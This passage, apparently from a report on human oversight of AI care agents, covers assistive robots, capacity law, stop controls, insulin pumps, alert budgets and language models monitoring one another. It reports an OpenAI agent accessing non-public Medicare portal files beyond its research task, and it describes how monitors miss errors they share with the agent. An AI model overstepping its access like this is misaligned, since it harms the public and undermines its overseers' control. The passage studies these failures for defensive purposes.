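| It acts alone, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A professional steers it remotely | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user fully trusts that person |

A third party's involvement lowered the rating by about 2.0 points, and the robot acting autonomously lowered it by about 0.9. When both applied, the rating fell by less than the sum of the two separate drops. People can therefore feel fairly in control of a robot that acts alone if they have set it up themselves.

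This finding complicates human oversight, because a remote nurse is also a third party. Adding overseers to protect someone could leave her feeling less in command of her own home. The comparison is loose, though, because the third party in the survey had either programmed the robot or steered its every movement, whereas a nurse would mostly receive alerts.

Preferences also depended on risk. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants favoured the robots that act alone. For fetching medicine after surgery or preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly chose to steer the robot themselves and ranked the manufacturer's autonomous robot last. Participants were all between 18 and 34 and responded to descriptions, so older or disabled people who live with such a robot may feel differently.

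Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested a real robot arm. Under shared control, the software blends two commands:

output = α × the robot's command + (1 − α) × the person's command

Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robotic arm to objects with help from a computer. The value α sets how much the computer steers, from 0, where the person steers alone, to 1, where the computer chooses the direction. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths but participants felt less in control. Sense of agency tended to be higher when the arm took a longer path, with a correlation of 0.52.

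The participants could then set α themselves with a dial that started at 0.5. In 53.6% of trials, the average setting was at or close to 0.5, and in two-thirds nobody changed it during the task. Collier and colleagues suspect that the starting value influenced people and that using the dial took too much attention. If few people using a care service ever change a setting, whoever chose the default has in effect decided for them.

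Collier and colleagues recruited from the general population and caution that their findings don't apply directly to disabled users, but studies with disabled people have had broadly similar results. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), Goldau, Pascher and colleagues asked people with limited arm mobility how much automation they wanted, from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants wanted to stay independent of technical devices but agreed that some automation would help or was even essential.

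*Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm either manually or in an automatic mode. The automatic mode took less effort, but its users were less satisfied. Their satisfaction fell sharply when the robot made errors, whereas satisfaction with manual control barely depended on how well people performed. Participants may have forgiven their own mistakes more easily than the machine's.

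### Ten meals with a feeding robot

Being fed by another person means eating at that person's pace. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm built to change this and designed with two men who had quadriplegia. The user selects a bite on a phone or tablet, can pause the arm at any time and can steer it directly.

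Five users and one of the co-designers each ate a meal with the feeding system in a university cafeteria, office or conference room. Across the six meals, they resolved 47 problems themselves, and researchers had to step in 24 times. Users reported more control and independence than when a caregiver fed them. However, eating was slow, with a median time per bite between 1 minute and almost 2.5 minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

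The co-designer then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. In some light, the software located his face so unreliably that he didn't want the fork to approach by itself, so he steered it himself. He later found a resting position from which a single button press brought the fork to his mouth. The researchers had not anticipated this solution, which he could work out because they had given him control over settings that a more cautious designer might have locked.

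He called it "weirdly empowering" to decide what to eat, even though it took him longer. But he still depended on others to cut the food and set up the robot, and he thought caregivers would reasonably prefer to feed him if the preparation took too long. One man's experience over five days, with researchers present, can't show how people would use the robot over months.

### When control costs too much effort

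The same man did not want control over everything. When the researchers showed him how the robot represented the obstacles around him and discussed ways to customise that representation, he asked them to automate it completely because the thought of it made his head hurt.

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) compared levels of automation in an earlier feeding robot. Ten people with mobility impairments tried it in a laboratory and eight more watched videos. In one version, the user chose how to pick up the food, when to bring it and how to offer it. The other versions automated one of these steps. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in ratings between the levels, though with so few people they could easily have missed one.

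The participants' comments are more informative. One participant with quadriplegia disliked the step-by-step version and wanted to give a single command while keeping control of the speed. Another, who had a robotic arm without automation at home, estimated he would need about 45 minutes to bring one piece of fruit to his mouth, whereas trials in the study took 1.5 minutes on average. A third wanted the robot to work alone until something failed and then ask him how to proceed. A home-care agent could often escalate to the person receiving care in the same way before contacting a nurse.

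*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) cites earlier evidence that people prefer more assistance with difficult tasks, even when it leaves them with less control. According to *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), preferences also vary with age, level of disability, living arrangements and familiarity with technology. A service therefore can't determine the right amount of control from a diagnosis.

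Someone who hands over a whole task can still be in command of it. *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025), a survey of ethics for household agents, describes this as deciding to delegate, where the user chooses when to give up control and can always take it back. In the invented service, a woman might let the agent arrange all her visits because phone calls exhaust her, provided she can cancel that arrangement as easily as she made it.

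### Deciding who sets the terms

Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) argue in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* that designers of assistive technology are wrong to aim for independence alone. The researchers collected 605 papers on the social side of accessibility, published between 2011 and 2025, and selected 90 that examined it in depth. They extracted 362 concepts, grouped them into themes and then interpreted the results with theories from psychology, sociology and disability studies.

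Many of the papers treated autonomy as doing things without help, which can work against what people want. One smartwatch system meant to make children more autonomous reduced their parents' involvement, including for children who preferred to work with their parents.

Jang and colleagues instead propose *relational sovereignty* as the goal, meaning a disabled person's recognised authority to choose between acting alone and relying on others, and to set the terms. The central question changes from "Can they do it?" to "Do they get to decide?" The table applies their four categories to the invented home-care service.

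| | Others dictate the terms | The person sets the terms and others uphold them |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting alone** | The service cuts her visits because the agent can remind her to eat | She takes her tablets herself and turns the reminders off |
| **Relying on others** | Her daughter gets daily reports that she never agreed to | She asks the agent to tell her daughter when the tablets run low |

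By this standard, a person gains when she moves from the left column to the right, and moving from help to self-reliance isn't progress in itself. "Recognised" is also a strict requirement. If she presses "stop sharing" and the service treats it as a request that it may decline, the button gives her no authority.

The review by Jang and colleagues can't show how often technology takes decisions away from disabled people, because they chose papers with many such conflicts. They also drew on English-language work in their own research field, mostly from wealthier countries, and call their analysis one interpretation among several.

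Their idea fits the 2019 definition of human in command well and adds that the human should be the disabled person. It is less useful when her terms require someone else's labour, for instance if she wants her daughter to bring every meal. It also leaves open whose decision counts when a person wants different things on Tuesday morning and Tuesday night.

### When the ability to decide comes and goes

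Mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Someone with dementia may be able to decide who hears about her day but not whether to take a new blood thinner. At other times this may change, and she may be able to make both decisions in the morning but neither when she is tired. A permanent "lacks capacity" setting in the agent would therefore often be wrong.

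The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, presumes that people have the capacity to make their own decisions. Others must try to help a person decide before treating them as unable to, and an unwise decision alone does not prove incapacity. Under the Act, someone who can remember the relevant facts only briefly may still be able to decide.

The agent should not judge capacity itself. It can notice that someone has given three contradictory instructions in a day and pass that on to a nurse. Meanwhile, who may change a setting could depend on what the change does:

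- If it reduces what the agent does or reports, the person's own word is enough and it takes effect at once.
- If it removes protection against serious harm, a nurse arranges another form of protection and talks to her the same day.
- If it gives anyone else more information, money or control, it waits until a nurse has confirmed it with her in private, preferably on two different days.

Relatives and carers may change only what she has delegated to them. The third rule protects her if a visitor tells her what to say or speaks to the agent in her place.

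Earlier wishes are harder to apply when they conflict with what the person wants now. Suppose a woman writes, while well, that the agent should keep her son informed even if she later becomes confused and objects. She knew her own values and foresaw this situation, and that is a strong reason to follow her instruction. But she couldn't know how the reports would feel years later, or whether she would still trust her son. English law makes a valid advance refusal of medical treatment binding, while people deciding for someone without capacity must consider that person's other written wishes but need not follow them.

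A reasonable rule is for the agent to follow a person's earlier instruction until she expresses a different wish. If she objects, the agent suspends the instruction and a nurse finds out what she wants now. If she can't decide even with support, the nurse should give the earlier instruction considerable weight. She can also name in advance someone to help her at that point.

A carer may sometimes need to immediately overrule the person receiving care. If an 85-year-old woman has fallen, is bleeding, and tells the agent to cancel the call for help because she is late for school, a carer should let the call go through. Three conditions justify this: she can't make this decision now, serious harm is likely before anyone can help her decide, and no milder step would prevent it. If she refuses a vitamin tablet, none of these conditions holds. The override should also expire automatically within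 a day, so that one bad evening doesn't permanently change her settings.

A person whose carer overrules her choice of setting needs a way to contest the change that doesn't go through the agent or that carer. A card by the telephone could give the number of an independent advocate. If she complains to the agent, it should pass on her words, unedited, to someone outside the dispute. The setting should return to what she chose unless that person finds a reason to keep the change.

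### Stopping an agent without speaking, seeing or pressing

A right to stop the agent is useless to someone who can't operate the control. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, the only way to turn off the imagined robots was to flip a switch on the machine, and many people who need such a robot could not reach it.

The feeding robots offer better models. Nanavati and colleagues placed a standard accessibility button where each user could press it. Other researchers have used custom gestures, according to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), which also mentions a test in which 11 older adults controlled a commercial feeding robot by speech. Every method fails in some situations, so each person needs at least two that don't fail in the same situations.

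| If someone cannot | Possible stop control | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Speak** | Button near the hand, head or foot, or a gesture | After a fall, or when she lies in a different position |
| **See** | Button she can find by touch, or a spoken command that the agent confirms aloud | The button has moved, or the room is noisy |
| **Press a button** | Voice, eye movement, or a tube that responds to breath | While she is chewing or coughing |
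| **Do any of these reliably** | The agent acts only while she shows willingness, and a carer can stop it | Someone misreads the sign |

In the study by Nanavati and colleagues, people who used voice control or a mouth joystick couldn't operate it while chewing or talking. A machine that puts food in someone's mouth may need to be stopped urgently at those moments, so the separate stop button matters.

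The last row suits people who can communicate very little. In its automatic mode, the robot tested by Bhattacharjee and colleagues approached only when it detected an open mouth, so a person could refuse a bite by keeping her mouth closed. This is a humane default, but a robot can mistake a yawn for consent. A carer who knows how the person shows dislike should teach others the signs, and the service should write them down.

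People will also trigger easy-to-use stop controls by accident. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), eight people with motor impairments completed 99 of 100 feeding attempts, and the only failure came from an accidental press of the stop button. That is a worthwhile trade for a sensitive control if the user can restart the robot easily.

The right response to a broken stop control depends on the task. Nanavati and colleagues made their robot arm stop if it received no "all clear" message for half a second. For medicine reminders, the same rule would leave someone without help whenever the internet failed. The invented agent should keep sending reminders from the confirmed list and alert the nurse that the stop control is offline. "Making the power to stop and overrule work in daily use" covers the harder case of automated insulin delivery.

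### The privacy cost of oversight

Noticing a missed dose requires some record of whether the person took it. At 60 actions a day, the hypothetical agent creates 21,900 records a year about one person. Anyone who read them could work out when she sleeps, who visits and how often she forgets things. Chandra and Navneet describe this conflict for household agents in general, which need detailed knowledge of someone's routines to give useful help without prompting, but erode that person's privacy by collecting it at home.

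People notice the loss of privacy even in harmless tasks. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, more than a third of participants raised concerns about security or trust when considering robots to water plants and fetch mail. Some worried that a remote operator would see their packages or address. Carers and visitors also lose privacy, usually without having agreed to it.

A service can reduce the loss of privacy by recording that someone confirmed a dose and discarding the audio. The nurse on duty needs alerts and the related history, but not a record of the whole day. Relatives should see only what the person receiving care has chosen to share, and she should be able to ask at any time who received what information about her.

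Deleting all records quickly would go too far. The harm in the kidney case built up over three weeks, so an inspector with one week of records could not have reconstructed it. The service might keep the essential records for three months and open them only for inspections, complaints and emergencies. If someone refuses even this, the service should tell them plainly which functions it can't supervise without records, and let them choose whether to give up those functions.

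### A woman tells the agent to stop contacting her daughter

Suppose a woman of 78 with early memory loss uses the invented agent. When she joined the service, she agreed that the agent would message her daughter every evening about her medicines and visits, and phone the daughter after a fall or two missed doses of a heart medicine. One Tuesday evening she tells the agent to stop contacting her daughter.

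She may have quarrelled with her daughter, or she may find the reports humiliating. She may have forgotten that she agreed to them, or a visitor may have told her what to say. She may mean only the evening messages and still want her daughter to know about a fall. The agent can't tell which of these is true.

| Option | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop all contact and do nothing else** | It follows her words, and nobody can take back a message once her daughter has read it | Nobody may learn that she has fallen or missed her heart medicine |
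| **Continue until a nurse has assessed her** | It protects her if she is confused or under pressure | It overrules her because of a diagnosis, before anyone has found a problem with her decision |
| **Hold her to the earlier agreement** | She made it when her memory was better | She agreed to messages, not to messages against her will |
| **Appear to agree but keep reporting** | Her daughter stays informed and nobody argues | It deceives her about who is in command, and she may never trust the agent again |
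| **Stop the messages, send safety alerts to a nurse, and have the nurse visit** | It follows her wish and keeps the protection | It takes staff time, and she may not want the nurse to know either |

The last option is best because missing an evening report does her little harm, whereas an unwanted report can't be undone. The safety alerts matter more, but they are meant to get help to her, and a nurse can arrange that. If the daughter is the only person nearby with a key, the service has to find another keyholder quickly.

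The agent should tell the woman that it has stopped messages to her daughter and will send any warning about falls or the heart medicine to a nurse. The nurse visits the next morning, when the woman is usually at her best, and talks to her alone. She asks what the woman wants, whether that applies in emergencies, and what staff should say if her daughter calls. If a service for 200 people received two such requests a week in total, and each took 45 minutes, it would spend an hour and a half a week on them.

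If the woman understands the consequences and still wants the contact to stop, the setting stays. Staff shouldn't ask her again every few days, because repeated questions can wear someone down until she gives in. If she has forgotten the request and is happy for the messages to resume, they can. If she keeps changing her mind, the nurse could suggest a compromise, such as a weekly message that the woman hears and approves before it goes out.

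If the mother can't decide even with help, the nurse and others who know her have to work out what she would most likely want. The earlier agreement, her objection and her history with her daughter all count as evidence. A power of attorney would not automatically entitle the daughter to reports. In England and Wales, an attorney for health and welfare may decide only what the mother can't decide herself.

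The daughter will notice that the reports have stopped. Staff should not make up a technical fault to explain this, and can tell her that they share information only with her mother's agreement. They should still listen to her. If she says that a new acquaintance has started handling her mother's money, the service must look into it, and it can do so without giving the daughter the reports.

The outcome could be very different if the daughter had bought the same agent privately. There would be no nurse to receive the alerts or visit in the morning, and the daughter might hold the only password. Unless the product lets her mother stop the reports and name another contact, the mother may have to unplug the agent to stop them, and she would then lose her medicine reminders too.

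## Making the power to stop and overrule work in daily use

An agent's earlier actions still have effects after a nurse presses stop. It may already have sent an order to the pharmacy or messaged someone to skip a tablet, and the person at home still needs her medicine that evening. The EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system can halt in a safe state, but a care service has to work out what that state is for each of its agent's functions.

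### After someone presses stop

A stop, like any other enforced limit, has to work outside the model. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how developers build agents, treats approval and interruption as constraints that the agent cannot bypass. For a care agent, this could mean that the ordering software rejects every request from the agent's login as soon as someone presses stop.

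A complete stop has five steps:

1. The software blocks new actions of the halted kind.
2. It cancels pending actions and asks each outside system, such as the pharmacy's, to confirm.
3. It lists what the agent has already done and how long staff can still reverse each action.
4. A named person accepts the open tasks. Until she does, the software keeps calling the next person on the list.
5. That person makes sure that any protection the agent provided continues in another way.

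For functions that are dangerous to halt, such as medicine reminders, the replacement has to be ready before the software blocks anything.

Suppose a nurse in the invented home-care service halts prescription orders at 2:10 pm on a Friday because the agent has doubled someone's dose. Nine orders are open:

| State of the order | Number | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet sent | 5 | The software cancels them, and the nurse decides which ones people still need |
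| Sent, and the pharmacy confirms the cancellation | 2 | The nurse places a corrected order where necessary |
| Medicine already handed over | 1 | The nurse phones the person before the next dose |
| Sent, but the pharmacy's system doesn't reply | 1 | The nurse phones the pharmacy and assumes the order will go through until she hears otherwise |

A screen that reported "9 orders stopped" would be wrong about two of them. The seven real cancellations could also leave someone without tablets over the weekend, so the list should show how many days of medicine each person has left.

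### Insulin pumps, where neither on nor off is safe

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin around the clock. Too much can make them lose consciousness, and too little for several hours can start a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Automated insulin delivery combines a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm that sets the dose. The algorithm is much simpler than an agent because it doesn't plan or choose tools, but it acts too often for anyone to approve each dose.

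Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G System Technical Guide* describes one such system, an insulin pump that adjusts its background dose every five minutes. It calculates the dose from the gap between measured and target glucose, how fast glucose is changing, and the insulin still active from earlier doses. The pump can also add a correction dose if the user forgot to take insulin for a meal or underestimated the carbohydrates in it.

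The user remains in command of the insulin pump. She picks one of three glucose targets with a clinician's help, and she can suspend insulin or turn off the automated mode. She can't turn off two of the warnings, one that sounds when glucose falls below 54 mg/dL and one that sounds when it stays at 250 mg/dL for three hours. If she doesn't clear an alert, the pump beeps and vibrates after about five minutes and may sound a siren after ten.

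The pump's "max bolus" setting limits only the size of a single dose that the user programs, to 10 units unless she changes it. It doesn't affect what the algorithm delivers automatically. Anyone buying an agent should ask whether each limit applies to the software, the user or both.

The pump's safe state depends on the problem. MiniMed's support page *Returning to SmartGuard feature* lists the conditions that end the automated mode.

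| Problem | What the pump does | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The pump has no usable sensor readings | It bases background insulin on past delivery for up to four hours | Restore the sensor |
| Four hours pass without usable readings | The automated mode may end | Manage her doses manually. To return, she follows the steps on the screen, such as entering a blood glucose reading |
| A single fault occurs in the pump | It suspends insulin, after delivering at most 0.2 units in error | Get insulin another way |
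| Glucose is low, or heading there, in manual mode | It pauses insulin, but only if she has turned this feature on | Treat the low glucose if necessary |

The manual mode also needs preparation, because its background rate is zero until someone programs it. The fallback works only if the user and her clinician have set a suitable rate beforehand. Similarly, if staff halt the invented home-care agent when the last confirmed medicine list is out of date, the reminders that continue will be wrong.

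Even a good alarm can be slow. The pump detects a blocked tube only after enough insulin has failed to get through. At a background rate of 1 unit an hour, this takes 3 hours and 21 minutes on average. At the lowest rate, 0.025 units an hour, it takes more than seven days, though glucose readings would normally reveal the problem much earlier. A care service should check how long each alarm takes to go off for the people who make the least use of the function it monitors.

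### How often users have to take over

Takeovers are now fairly rare. In the pump's pivotal trial, *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2022), participants left the automated mode 1.2 times a week on average, most often because they had turned it off themselves, missed a calibration or let a sensor expire. About a quarter of these exits happened at night, or roughly one every three weeks. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* (2022) found 0.9 exits a week among 4,120 users, with 0.5 started by users and 0.4 by the system. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* (2020) found 5.1 exits a week.

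An insulin delivery system can run in automated mode nearly all the time and still depend on its user. In 2026, *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* reported 94% to 97% of time in automated mode over six months. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*, also from 2026, reported a median of 97%, or all but about 43 minutes a day. The children in that study, or their families, still started a median of 4.7 doses a day themselves.

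People who rarely take over may not know how. *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults* (2026) reports interviews with users who had recently become more active. Their insulin pumps kept dosing for their earlier, less active lives, and some users had low glucose several times a day. Health staff advised them to use manual mode until the pump had adapted. Nobody had taught them how to handle this, and manual mode could be hard for people used to automation.

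*Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* (2026) followed roughly 100 people for a year after they started on an automated system. It recorded seven user errors, such as choosing the wrong mode or dose. But episodes of severe low glucose in which the person needed help fell from eight in the year before to three in the year after. The study had no comparison group, but the system may well have made people safer overall while introducing a new kind of mistake.

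An automatic halt can also do harm if it responds to false information. Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, describes 14 days of a ten-year-old's care. Pressure on the sensor produced false readings, the system suspended insulin, and the child's glucose then rose too high. The carers made 18 manual corrections and had to intervene on 85.7% of nights. One selected case can't establish how common this is, but it illustrates why someone should check the cause of an automatic stop before assuming it protects the patient.

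Users don't always need to leave the automated mode to overrule it. Royston, Bergford and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″*, analysed a year of data from 7,464 users of CamAPS FX, an automated insulin system that users can temporarily tell to give more insulin ("Boost") or less ("Ease-off"). People spent less time with low glucose during Boost than at other times. This doesn't prove that Boost is safe in every situation, because they mostly used it when their glucose was already high. The invented home-care agent could offer similar commands, such as "no changes to her plan until Monday", so that a nurse can limit what it does without stopping it completely.

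### Handover messages and action records

Whoever takes over from an agent needs to know what it has done and what will happen next. Suppose the invented agent stops on day 9 of the kidney case, when the woman on ibuprofen feels sick and asks to postpone her blood test. A usable handover message would contain:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| **Reason for the handover** | She feels sick, is drinking little and wants to postpone a safety test |
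| **Who must respond, and by when** | The nurse on duty, by 11 am |
| **What the agent has done** | It requested two more weeks of ibuprofen on day 7, and the pharmacy has handed them over |
| **What it has left alone** | Tomorrow's blood test is still booked |
| **What it doesn't know** | Whether she has taken today's tablets |
| **What happens if nobody responds** | The next ibuprofen reminder is due at 1 pm. The software holds it back and calls a second nurse |
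| **Where the evidence is** | Her own message, the prescription and the medicine list |

The message should put these facts before any recommendation, to limit automation bias. Responsibility should pass to the nurse only when she accepts the case, because a delivery receipt doesn't show that anyone has read the message.

An action record has a different purpose, which is to let someone reconstruct events later. For each action, it should contain:

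- the time, the person concerned and the exact request that the agent sent
- the outside system's answer
- the information the agent used, as it stood at that moment
- the rule that permitted the action
- the versions of the model and of the scope table
- the name of anyone who approved, changed or stopped the action, and the reason.

The third item is easy to overlook. If the agent used an old dose and a nurse corrected the list an hour later, a record that links to the current list will make the agent's action look inexplicable. Software that the agent can't edit should write the record. The agent's explanation may be useful, but it is text the model produced and doesn't prove what caused the action.

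### Keeping alerts from piling up

More alerts don't necessarily lead to more help. *From perception to response*, a 2026 review of wearable monitors on hospital wards, describes a system that sent nurses 972 alerts, a median of 4.5 per patient per day. About 90% were for technical problems, such as system faults. Of the 94 alerts about a patient's condition, two reviewers judged 33 correct, 41 false and 20 unclear. Nurses therefore received about 29 alerts for each one about a patient's condition that the reviewers judged correct.

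Some people respond to so many alarms by ignoring them. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a 2025 review, cites a survey in which about a quarter of parents and carers admitted not reacting when a child's glucose alarm went off repeatedly. More automation doesn't necessarily reduce the burden. In *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* (2026), adults with automated insulin delivery reported more frequent and disruptive alarms than people with simpler devices, and were more likely to respond in harmful ways. Participants were surveyed only once, so the study can't show whether automation caused these differences. People whose diabetes was harder to manage may have been more likely to choose automation.

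Alerts pile up well before staff are busy all the time, because they arrive at irregular intervals. A standard queueing model shows how quickly this happens. If alerts arrive at random and each takes ten minutes on average, with the length varying a good deal, the average waiting times are:

| Alerts per hour | Share of one nurse's time | Average wait with one nurse | Average wait with two nurses |
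|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 5 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | 67% | 20 minutes | About 1 minute |
| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes | About 2 minutes |

If one nurse handled five alerts an hour, the average alert would wait almost an hour, even though the nurse would have ten minutes of each hour left. Real alerts also come in clusters, for example after the morning reminders, which makes the waits longer.

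A service can therefore start with the number of alerts its staff can handle and set the agent's thresholds to fit. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) compares warning systems for intensive care in a similar way. It fixes an alarm budget, the number of alarms allowed per occupied bed per day, and compares how many dangerous situations each system flags within that budget. It counts several alarms in the same eight-hour block as one, so a nurse could hear more alarms than the budget suggests.

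Another method is a quiet period, during which the software doesn't repeat an alert. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (2026) compared quiet periods of 12 and 24 hours in children's intensive care, to weigh the reduction in alerts against the share of emergencies that the software warns about. Emergencies were rare, with 504 in 60,251 patient-days, so even one alert per child per day would mean about 120 alerts for each emergency. A quiet period should end early if the patient gets worse or a new kind of problem appears.

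In the invented home-care service, technical faults could go to a technician unless they interrupt care, and questions about visits could wait for the coordinator. Only alerts that need clinical judgment would go to the nurse. A second nurse, perhaps shared with a neighbouring service, would take any urgent alert that nobody accepted within five minutes.

### When one model checks another

Software can review every action, which people can't. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which language models check one another, much as nurses, physicians and specialists do. One model decides which medical roles a case needs, and another assigns those roles to three tiers. Each agent returns a risk level, a confidence score from 0 to 1, its reasoning and a vote on whether to escalate. A single vote to escalate sends the case to the next tier, but the agents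 there may reject it. A final model then weighs all the opinions.

The system can also request a human clinician. It often did so when its agents were very confident, mostly in cases they rated as high or critical risk. This is sensible, because greater confidence that a patient is in danger is a stronger reason to call a clinician.

Kim and colleagues report that their tiered system outperformed other methods on four of five safety benchmarks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0% on a triage test, compared with 57.1% for the next best methods. On prompts written to provoke unsafe medical answers, it scored 64.6%, compared with 60.6%. Removing the lowest tier reduced performance the most, and using the strongest models only in that tier worked nearly as well as using them in every tier. This is probably because cases that the lowest tier wrongly clears never reach the higher tiers.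 In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

These results don't show that such a system could supervise a care agent. The benchmarks consist of separate questions, not weeks of actions, and language models graded some of the answers. The triage test measures whether a choice fits a given ethical priority, not whether the system recognises an emergency. The paper also describes lower scores as safer on the benchmark it used to compare the tiers, but treats higher scores as better in the results, presumably because the researchers reversed the scale. When they added agents told to play down risks and resist escalation, safety fell, though less than in two rival systems.

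An automated monitor helps least when it shares the agent's mistakes. Suppose the invented home-care agent gets 120 of its 12,000 daily actions wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct actions. The monitor would normally miss 12 errors a day. But if 30 of the errors come from an outdated medicine list that the monitor also relies on, it will miss all 30 and 9 of the other 90, or 39 in total. It will also raise 81 correct alerts and about 119 false ones. At ten minutes each, those 200 alerts would take about 33 hours of staff time a day.

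People therefore still have to decide what the monitor looks for and how many false alerts are acceptable. They also need to check a sample of what it clears against sources that neither model has used, such as by phoning the woman to ask what she took this morning. The monitor may be allowed to block an action by itself, but it shouldn't be able to release an action that is waiting for a nurse or reject an escalation meant for that nurse. Using a model from a different company may reduce shared mistakes, but it won't help if both models read the same wrong record.

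### The Medicare portal: 83 days until anyone was told

An incident in Australia shows what late detection costs. It did not involve a care system. An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament:

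| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a retrospective review | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
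| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the late notice and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the access.

The delay had several causes. Neither organisation noticed the access when it happened. After recording the incident, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the agency. Its email went to an address for security tips from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.

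In the kidney case, three weeks were enough to cause harm. A care service should therefore put a deadline for reporting incidents into its contract, such as a phone call within 24 hours, and name a contact who answers at night. It also needs its own checks, because the supplier may not know anything is wrong. Records must be kept long enough to be examined after a late report. The insulin pump keeps at least 35 days of history, which might not have covered the 54 days that passed before OpenAI recorded this incident. A service that kept records for three months would have had about a week left to examine them when the email arrived.

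### Testing whether overseers catch errors

When a service plants errors in its nurses' normal work, they should resemble errors the agent could make, such as a postponed test or a repeat order that should have ended.

Suppose the nurses in the invented service catch 40 of 50 planted errors. Their detection rate is 80%, but 50 errors are a small sample. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of planted errors and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

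(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The resulting interval is about 67% to 89%. The nurses review 36 actions a day, or about 13,100 a year. If 1% of those are wrong, the nurses see 131 errors a year. At a detection rate of 80%, they would miss about 26 of them. They would miss about 43 at the low end of the interval and about 15 at the high end.

Planting more errors would narrow the range. If the nurses caught 160 of 200, the interval would be 74% to 85%. But at two a week, planting 200 would take almost two years, and both the agent and the staff would change in that time.

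The average can also hide a serious weakness. The nurses might have caught all 30 wrong quantities but only 10 of 20 postponed tests, so the service should report the results for each kind of error separately. It should also count how many correct orders the nurses refuse, because a nurse who refused everything would catch all 50 planted errors.

### Timed stop drills

A stop drill should run from the first alert until the patient is safe, because pressing the button may take five seconds but finding someone to phone 200 people takes an hour. Testers can record when the nurse notices the problem, when she halts the function, when the last pending action is cancelled or accounted for, and when a person takes over the care. They then compare the agent's list with the pharmacy's records.

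Most drills can use test patients. The service should hold some drills at night, with a temporary nurse on duty or the internet connection switched off, since stops are most likely to fail then. It should also practise running reminders without the agent, because the insulin users who had to return to manual mode without training found it hard.

A series of successful drills is encouraging but limited evidence. If 20 drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be about 14%. Staff learn more from a failure, because it shows them something they can fix, such as an expired login.

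### Reviewing cases that never reached a person

Reviewing escalated cases can't show which cases the agent should have escalated but didn't, so someone also has to read a random sample of the cases it handled alone. In the invented service, a clinician might read 40 one-week histories a month in which the agent escalated nothing, spending 15 minutes on each. If 2 of the 40 should have reached a nurse, the rate is 5%. That would mean about 35 missed cases among 700 such histories, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 115.

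The sample is too small to measure the rate precisely, but two missed cases are enough to justify looking for a common cause. The clinician should also read the history of everyone who has had an unplanned hospital admission, because a random sample will rarely include the worst outcomes.

### What override rates can and cannot show

Override rates are cheap to collect and hard to interpret. In the 2026 study of young people with new type 1 diabetes, the median rate of overriding the pump's dose calculator was between 2% and 4%, depending on age. The calculator may have been right nearly every time, or families may have accepted its answers without checking. Planted errors can help to separate these explanations:

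| | Staff catch most planted errors | Staff miss many planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Few overrides** | The agent is probably doing well | Staff are probably not checking |
| **Many overrides** | The agent is probably making many mistakes, or its rules don't fit the patients | Staff may be refusing actions out of habit or distrust |

A target for overrides would make the figure useless, because staff could meet it by refusing or accepting orders at random. A sudden change in the figure is more informative. If overrides double in the week after a software update, a clinician should read the orders that the nurses refused.

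### Results that should narrow the agent's scope or suspend it

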